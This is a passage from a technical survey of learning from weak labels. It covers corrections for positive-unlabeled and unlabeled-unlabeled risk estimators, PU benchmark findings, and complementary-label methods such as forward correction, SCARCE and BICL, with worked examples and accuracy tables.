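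The true value of each part can't be negative, so Lu and colleagues correct each part separately. They multiply any estimate below zero by an adjustable factor that is zero or negative. A factor of zero replaces the estimate with zero, as in nnPU. A factor of −1 takes the absolute value, so −0.06 counts as 0.06, and a factor of −0.5 makes it count as 0.03. With a negative factor, the objective rises as a part falls further below zero, so ordinary training pushes that part back up, much like nnPU's reversed step. They prove consistency under assumptions like those for nnPU, including that the true value of each part stays above some positive constant.

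The table shows average test accuracy over five runs when positives make up 60% of one set and 40% of the other. The corrected networks use the adjustable factor. Best-epoch accuracy is the final accuracy plus the drop that Lu and colleagues report between the best epoch and the end of training.

| Dataset | Linear model, uncorrected | Deep network, uncorrected, at the end | Deep network, uncorrected, best epoch | Deep network, corrected, at the end |
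|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.2% | 53.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 63.0% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 77.7% | 60.1% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 57.3% | 81.2% | 78.3% |

By the end of training, uncorrected deep networks performed far worse than linear models, while corrected ones performed two to five percentage points better. The uncorrected networks had been slightly better still at their best epoch, so the correction preserved what the networks had already learned rather than helping them learn more. Stopping training at that epoch could have worked as well as the correction, but finding the best epoch in this table required labeled test data.

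### Choosing a model without negative examples

Researchers have proposed dozens of PU methods since 2017 and tested them under inconsistent conditions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 of them on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and two smaller datasets of digits and letters. The team is not neutral, because it includes Niu and Sugiyama, who helped invent three of the methods, uPU, nnPU and PUbN. Sugiyama also co-authored a fourth, GLWS.

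Many earlier papers tuned their methods on validation data with labeled negatives, which PU learning is supposed to do without. The benchmark instead tests two criteria that need only positive and unlabeled validation data. The first is proxy accuracy:

proxy accuracy = 2π × (share of labeled positives called positive) + (share of the whole population sample called negative)

On average this equals the true accuracy plus π, so it ranks classifiers correctly given enough data. The earlier classifier recognizes 8 of 10 clicked ads and predicts "liked" for 38 of 100, so its score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.62 = 1.26. Subtracting π = 0.4 gives an accuracy of 86%, which matches the earlier risk of 0.14.

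The second criterion is a proxy for the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. It treats the unlabeled examples as negatives and doesn't require π. It measures how well a classifier ranks examples, but not whether the cutoff between the classes is in the right place. In one CIFAR-10 task, nnPU reached 82.0% accuracy when Wang and colleagues selected models by proxy accuracy, and 75.6% when they selected by proxy AUC.

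The lack of negatives greatly reduced the accuracy of some methods. Holistic-PU, published in 2023, had an accuracy of 81.8% on the same task when the selection was based on true labels, but only 50.2%, about the same as guessing, when it was based on proxy accuracy. Most methods lost far less, typically 0.5 to 3 percentage points.

### When labeled positives leave the unlabeled set

The benchmark also revealed a mismatch between how researchers derive PU methods and how they test them. uPU and nnPU assume the two-sample setting, where the unlabeled data are a separate sample of the whole population. In the one-sample setting, the labeled positives are removed from the unlabeled set, which lowers that set's class prior, as in the earlier example of the clicked ads.

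If a share c of the positives receive labels, the class prior in the remaining unlabeled data falls from π to (1 − c)π/(1 − cπ). Suppose a user likes 40 of 100 ads and clicks 20 of the ones they like. Removing those 20 leaves 80 ads, of which 20 are liked, so the prior falls from 0.4 to 0.25. A method that still uses 0.4 subtracts too much. Even for a perfect classifier, it estimates the negative part of the risk as 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, and nnPU then corrects for overfitting that has not happened. The error grows with the number of labels, and in tests by Wang and colleagues, uncalibrated methods got worse as the number of labeled positives increased.

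Their solution, which they call calibration, is to put the labeled positives back into the unlabeled set when computing that set's loss. Kiryo and colleagues had in effect done this in 2017 by using the whole training set as unlabeled data. The next table shows how calibration affects the test accuracy of the six two-sample methods on CIFAR-10, with proxy accuracy as the selection criterion. The positives are airplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks in Case 1, and birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks in Case 2. Of the two versions of nnPU, only nnPU-GA uses the reversed gradient step.

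| Method | Case 1, uncalibrated | Case 1, calibrated | Case 2, uncalibrated | Case 2, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU | 80.2% | 85.9% | 66.2% | 77.2% |
| nnPU | 82.0% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| nnPU-GA | 84.3% | 85.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| PUSB | 81.5% | 86.2% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| VPU | 84.9% | 86.4% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| Dist-PU | 81.6% | 87.1% | 73.5% | 72.6% |

Calibration helped in 11 of these 12 comparisons. The exception is Dist-PU in Case 2, which declined slightly, well within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues' claim that calibration "consistently improves" two-sample methods is a little too strong. On one ImageNette task, calibration lowered Dist-PU from 64.0% to 60.4% and hardly changed nnPU-GA. It also reduced nnPU's AUC in all four image tasks when proxy accuracy guided the selection, in one of them from 86.6% to 83.9%.

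The table also shows that the non-negative correction helps less after calibration. Without calibration, nnPU beats uPU by 1.8 points in Case 1 and 8.1 in Case 2, but with calibration the two are within half a point of each other. On ImageNette, calibrated nnPU keeps a lead of 1.5 to 1.9 points. One likely reason for the small gaps is that the benchmark saves each network every 100 training steps and keeps the version with the best validation score, so uPU can stop before it overfits. This fits the UU results, where uncorrected networks were just as good as corrected ones at their best epoch. The correction helps most when an analyst can't choose the stopping point reliably.

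### No method wins everywhere

Under selection by proxy accuracy, a different method was the most accurate on each of the four image tasks: calibrated Dist-PU and calibrated PUSB on CIFAR-10, and P3MIX-C and CVIR on ImageNette. None of the four is by Niu or Sugiyama, so bias toward their own methods is less of a concern. Dist-PU was the most accurate in CIFAR-10 Case 1 but among the weaker methods in Case 2. Calibrated uPU, whose estimator dates from 2015, was within two points of the best method in both cases.

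At about the same time, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a separate benchmark, *PU-Bench*. They ran 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight datasets and found trade-offs between accuracy and the amount of computation required. Wang and colleagues object that *PU-Bench* uses validation data with true labels, so its scores may be optimistic for real PU problems.

In the Wang benchmark's image tasks, half of the classes are positive, so the results may not carry over to problems such as fraud detection, where positives are rare. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) points out that when positives are rare, the positive term of the nnPU risk is close to zero and the unlabeled data dominate. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a classifier that labels them all legitimate has a risk of just 0.01, so even a perfectly accurate risk estimate would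 not show that the classifier is useless. Zavitsanos and Paliouras keep the non-negative correction but use a loss that gives more weight to examples the model finds hard to classify. They report state-of-the-art results on imbalanced datasets and also applied the method to detecting misstatements in company accounts.

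## How can a classifier learn from labels that say what an example is not?

PU and UU learning separate only two classes. With complementary labels, risk rewriting also works for problems with more.

### From yes-or-no questions to a risk estimate

Complementary labels can come from asking workers whether an example belongs to a randomly chosen class. If there are ten classes and an image shows a cat, a worker who answers accurately is equally likely to rule out any of the other nine.

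In 2017, Ishida, Niu, Weihua Hu and Sugiyama based the first method for complementary labels on this property, known as the uniform assumption. With K classes, each wrong class has a probability of 1/(K − 1) of being the complementary label. Their method worked only with certain symmetric losses, much like the 2014 PU estimator. This ruled out cross-entropy, the usual loss in deep learning, which is −ln of the probability the network gives to the true class.

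The 2019 estimator of Ishida and colleagues works with any loss. It starts by adding up an example's losses for all K classes, as though each in turn were the true one. The total consists of the loss for the true class and K − 1 losses for wrong classes. Under the uniform assumption, the loss for the complementary label equals the mean of those K − 1 losses on average. Subtracting it K − 1 times therefore leaves the loss for the true class:

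rewritten loss = (sum of the losses for all K classes) − (K − 1) × (loss for the complementary label)

If a network gives classes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and class 1 is the true one, the cross-entropy losses for the three classes add up to 5.12.

| Class | Probability | Loss if this class were true | Rewritten loss if the label is "not this class" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.80 | 0.22 | (cannot occur) |
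| 2 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 5.12 − 2 × 1.90 = 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 5.12 − 2 × 3.00 = −0.88 |

The two possible labels are equally likely, and the mean of 1.32 and −0.88 is 0.22, which is the ordinary loss. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but either label alone gives a value that is off by 1.10, five times the loss itself.

For a fixed classifier, these errors mostly cancel out over many examples. In training, however, each image usually keeps the same label, so a network can lower the rewritten loss without lowering the true loss. For example, if the label is "not class 3", the network can lower the probability of class 3 from 0.05 to 0.001 and add the difference to class 2. The rewritten loss then falls from −0.88 to −5.07, while the true loss stays at 0.22.

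### Correcting each class separately

The remedy resembles the nnPU correction, but it needs K cutoffs instead of one because no class has ordinary labels. The risk is a sum of K parts, one for each true class, and none of them can really be negative. The estimate for class k is:

part for class k = (average loss for class k over all the data) − (K − 1) × (share of examples labeled "not k") × (average loss for class k on those examples)

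One version of the correction replaces any negative part of the estimate with zero. Another, called gradient ascent, reverses the training step, as nnPU does, using only the negative parts. Ishida and colleagues found that, with flexible networks, gradient ascent worked best for most of training and the uncorrected estimate worked worst. With linear models, all three performed about equally well.

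### Forward correction

The main competing method, forward correction, came from Yu and colleagues in 2018. It uses a transition matrix, which gives the probability that each true class produces each complementary label. The method multiplies the network's predicted class probabilities by this matrix to predict the complementary label, then trains the network to make that prediction accurate.

In the example above, with uniform labels, the network's predicted probability for "not class 2" is (0.80 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425, and for "not class 3" it is (0.80 + 0.15)/2 = 0.475. The losses are 0.86 and 0.74, which are close together, and losses of this kind can't be negative. The objective no longer estimates the risk, but Yu and colleagues proved that minimizing it leads to the right classifier under certain conditions. Forward correction also allows for annotators who prefer some labels to others,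 if the analyst knows the matrix. The unbiased estimator can too, but it needs the inverse of the matrix, which does not always exist.

In 2019, Ishida and colleagues compared the methods using uniform labels generated by a program. On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent reached 36.8% accuracy and forward correction 30.8%. Gradient ascent also led by one or two points on Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, but on MNIST it reached 88.1%, slightly behind forward correction's 88.7%. Forward correction did much better in later tests, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

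### Why an unbiased estimate can train a network badly

Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020) questioned in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* whether an unbiased risk estimate is a good training objective. Two of them, Niu and Sugiyama, had helped devise the estimator. Training uses the gradient to determine the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. The gradient of an unbiased risk estimate is correct on average, but the gradient from a single label can still point in a very different direction from the true one.

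They trained the same networks on the same unbiased risk estimate in two ways. When each image kept one complementary label throughout, the estimate fell far below zero. When each image received a new random complementary label in every pass through the data, the estimate fluctuated but did not stay negative. This is good evidence that the overfitting comes from having a single fixed label per image, though drawing new labels isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the true class.

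Their alternative changes the order of the steps. The 2019 method replaces the zero-one loss with a smooth one and then rewrites the risk. Chou and colleagues rewrite the error rate first, which gives a simple formula:

error rate = (K − 1) × (share of examples for which the classifier predicts the ruled-out class)

If a ten-class classifier predicts the ruled-out class for 4% of examples, its error rate is 36%. The method substitutes a smooth loss only after this conversion. The loss penalizes a high probability, p, for the ruled-out class. One choice is −ln(1 − p), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2019 as negative learning. In the three-class example, it gives 0.16 for "not class 2" and 0.05 for "not class 3".

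On CIFAR-10, the squared error of the gradient was about 250 times smaller with this loss than with the unbiased estimator. A method whose gradients were all close to zero would also have a small squared error, so the direction of the gradient is a fairer test. The new losses also came closer to ordinary training in gradient direction. The next table shows the resulting test accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Unbiased estimator | Gradient ascent | Forward correction | Negative learning |
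|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 80.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 74.0% | 80.2% | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, small network | 54.3% | 65.7% | 64.5% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.9% | 37.4% | 50.6% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 29.1% | 41.1% | 54.6% | 53.9% |

With uniform labels, the forward-correction and negative-learning losses differ only by a constant, ln(K − 1), so they have the same gradients. The 12-point gap between them on Kuzushiji-MNIST must therefore come from the learning rate, chance or the implementation, so any single entry is weak evidence. Still, both losses beat gradient ascent by 10 to 13 points with both CIFAR-10 networks. Gradient ascent did better in the 2019 comparison, but that comparison used different optimizers and training settings.

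### One two-class problem for each class

Real annotators may not produce uniform labels, and estimating a transition matrix usually takes some examples whose true class is certain. In *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2023) proposed SCARCE, a method that needs neither uniform labels nor such examples. It assumes that labels are "selected completely at random", an idea from PU learning. Every image that is not a cat must have the same chance of being labeled "not cat", whatever it looks like. That chance can differ from class to class, so annotators may use "not airplane" more often than "not cat". An image can also have several complementary labels, or none.

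SCARCE then treats each class as a separate problem. For "cat", the images labeled "not cat" are confirmed negatives and all the others are unlabeled. This is PU learning with the classes swapped, and the same kind of subtraction gives the missing part of the risk:

positive part = (average loss on all images treated as cats) − (1 − π) × (average loss on confirmed non-cats treated as cats)

Suppose that 10% of images show cats, and a classifier predicts "cat" for 12% of all images and 5% of the confirmed non-cats. With the zero-one loss, the positive part is 0.88 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.025. The missed cats therefore make up 2.5% of all images, or a quarter of all cats. SCARCE takes the absolute value of any negative estimate, as in the UU correction. It adds up the risks for all the classes, trains one network with one output per class, and predicts the class with the highest output.

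Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE against six other methods on four image datasets, with five ways of generating labels and two networks for each dataset. By their statistical test, SCARCE was best or tied for best in 39 of 40 cases. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet. In the "biased" rows, the true class affects which wrong classes are likely to become labels, so SCARCE's assumption does not hold.

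| How the labels arise | Gradient ascent (2019) | SCARCE |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 46.9% | 42.7% |
| Biased, version a | 22.4% | 51.4% |
| Biased, version b | 21.5% | 50.5% |
| Selected completely at random, version a | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| Selected completely at random, version b | 30.7% | 38.4% |

SCARCE did best where its assumption fails, so the theory doesn't fully explain the results. It may have done best there because a label that depends on the true class carries more information about that class.

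The six methods compared with SCARCE did not include forward correction. In tests by Chou and colleagues, forward correction reached 50.6% and 54.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uniform labels. SCARCE reached 35.6% and 42.7% with the same types of network, but the comparison is rough because the training settings differed. SCARCE also needs the class priors, which it was given in these experiments. Small errors in the priors did little harm, but large ones reduced accuracy.

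### Labels from real people

All the results so far come from labels that a program generated from the true ones. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) at National Taiwan University instead collected complementary labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw an image with four randomly chosen classes and picked one that was wrong. Three workers labeled each image, in four datasets with 10 or 20 classes.

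The workers mistakenly ruled out the true class in 2.8% to 5.2% of cases. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, picking at random would do so only 10% of the time, and the workers did so 3.9% of the time. At the workers' rate, about 4% of cat images would be labeled "not cat", rather than none if the workers made no mistakes, compared with an average of about 11% of other images.

On CIFAR-10, the workers also favored "airplane" and "automobile" overall, but for images of vehicles they tended to pick animals. The share of images labeled "not airplane" therefore depends on what the image shows, which violates both SCARCE's assumption and the uniform one.

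Accuracy was much lower with human complementary labels than with generated ones. On CIFAR-10, forward correction with a uniform matrix dropped from 64.2% to 34.8%, and gradient ascent from 50.2% to 34.7%. Training on ordinary labels gave 82.8%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to wrong labels. As they removed the mistakes, accuracy approached the level for generated labels. Bias in the labels mattered less, though it made overfitting worse. A loss designed to tolerate wrong complementary labels reached only 20.2%.

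They also tested whether complementary labels are good enough for validation, a use that had been one of the main attractions of a risk estimate. Across ten methods on the human-labeled CIFAR-10 data, choosing the learning rate with the unbiased estimator instead of true labels lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points. Many published results rely on true labels for this choice, so the accuracies they report are probably somewhat higher than complementary labels alone would give.

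SCARCE performed fairly well with the human labels. Using all three labels per image, it reached 42% to 44% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR images, depending on the network. With 20 classes it reached about 20%, while none of the nine other methods exceeded 8.1%. The comparison again left out forward correction, which had reached 20.3% on the same 20-class images in the *CLImage* tests, using one label per image but with the advantage of a transition matrix computed from the true labels.

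### Making the labels biased on purpose

Complementary labels become less useful as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes, a label drawn uniformly from the incorrect classes rules out one class and leaves 99. Mai, Chiang and colleagues deliberately used non-uniform labels in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026). Mai did part of the work as an intern at AIP, and Niu and Sugiyama are co-authors.

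If annotators can only choose from a few wrong classes for each true class, the label works as a kind of code. Suppose that cats only ever receive the labels "not truck", "not apple", "not chair" or "not whale", and that few other classes can receive "not truck". An image labeled "not truck" is then quite likely to be a cat. Annotators don't know the true class in advance, so the method, BICL, uses groups of similar images instead:

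1. An encoder, a network pretrained without labels, converts each image into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the images into as many groups as there are classes.
2. The software draws four candidate classes at random for each group.
3. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, picks the candidate that does not fit each image.
4. Five true-labeled examples per class provide an estimate of the transition matrix, and forward correction or a similar method trains the classifier.

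With forward correction, accuracy rose from under 6% to over 46% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and from 4% to 32% on TinyImageNet-200 (200 classes). CIFAR-20, in the table below, contains the CIFAR-100 images grouped into 20 broader classes. The last column shows the results when Mai and colleagues asked the same vision-language model for the true class and trained a classifier on its answers.

| Dataset | Uniform complementary labels | BICL | Ordinary labels from the same annotator |
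|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-20 | 20.5% | 50.8% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.5% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 4.0% | 32.2% | 16.5% |

BICL outperformed training on ordinary labels on the three datasets with more classes, but did worse on CIFAR-10. This is encouraging because the usual worry about complementary labels is that asking for the right answer would work better. But the annotator, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, is a small model that had to choose each ordinary label from the full list of classes, and it often replied that an image was too blurry. A more capable model might make far fewer mistakes. The classifier trained on ordinary labels also didn't use the encoder or the true-labeled examples.

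Those examples may matter a great deal. In another test, Mai and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network directly on five true labels per class together with uniform, error-free complementary labels. It reached 44.5% on CIFAR-100 and 27.2% on TinyImageNet-200. They compared this with BICL's results from a larger network. With ResNet18, BICL reached 44.8% and 31.1%, leads of only 0.3 and 3.9 points.

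The method is also sensitive to its other components. On CIFAR-10, three alternative encoders produced labels with only about a third as much information about the true class, and accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, asking the annotator for the number of an option instead of its name lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and using four other vision-language models gave accuracies of 36% to 39% instead of 46.7%. Mai and colleagues have not yet tried BICL with human annotators.

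They also offer a theoretical explanation, in which a lower bound on the error falls as the labels become more informative. But the error itself need not fall with the bound, and they derive the bound by loosening a standard inequality that does not involve complementary labels. The evidence for BICL therefore comes from the experiments.

Classifiers trained with the older risk estimators learn little or nothing from these labels. On BICL's CIFAR-100 labels, gradient ascent and SCARCE both scored about 1%, no better than guessing. SCARCE assumes that the true class has no influence on which wrong classes annotators name, but BICL makes that influence as strong as it can. The unbiased estimator cannot be applied at all when there are many classes, because some of them never appear as complementary labels in BICL's data and the transition matrix therefore has no inverse.
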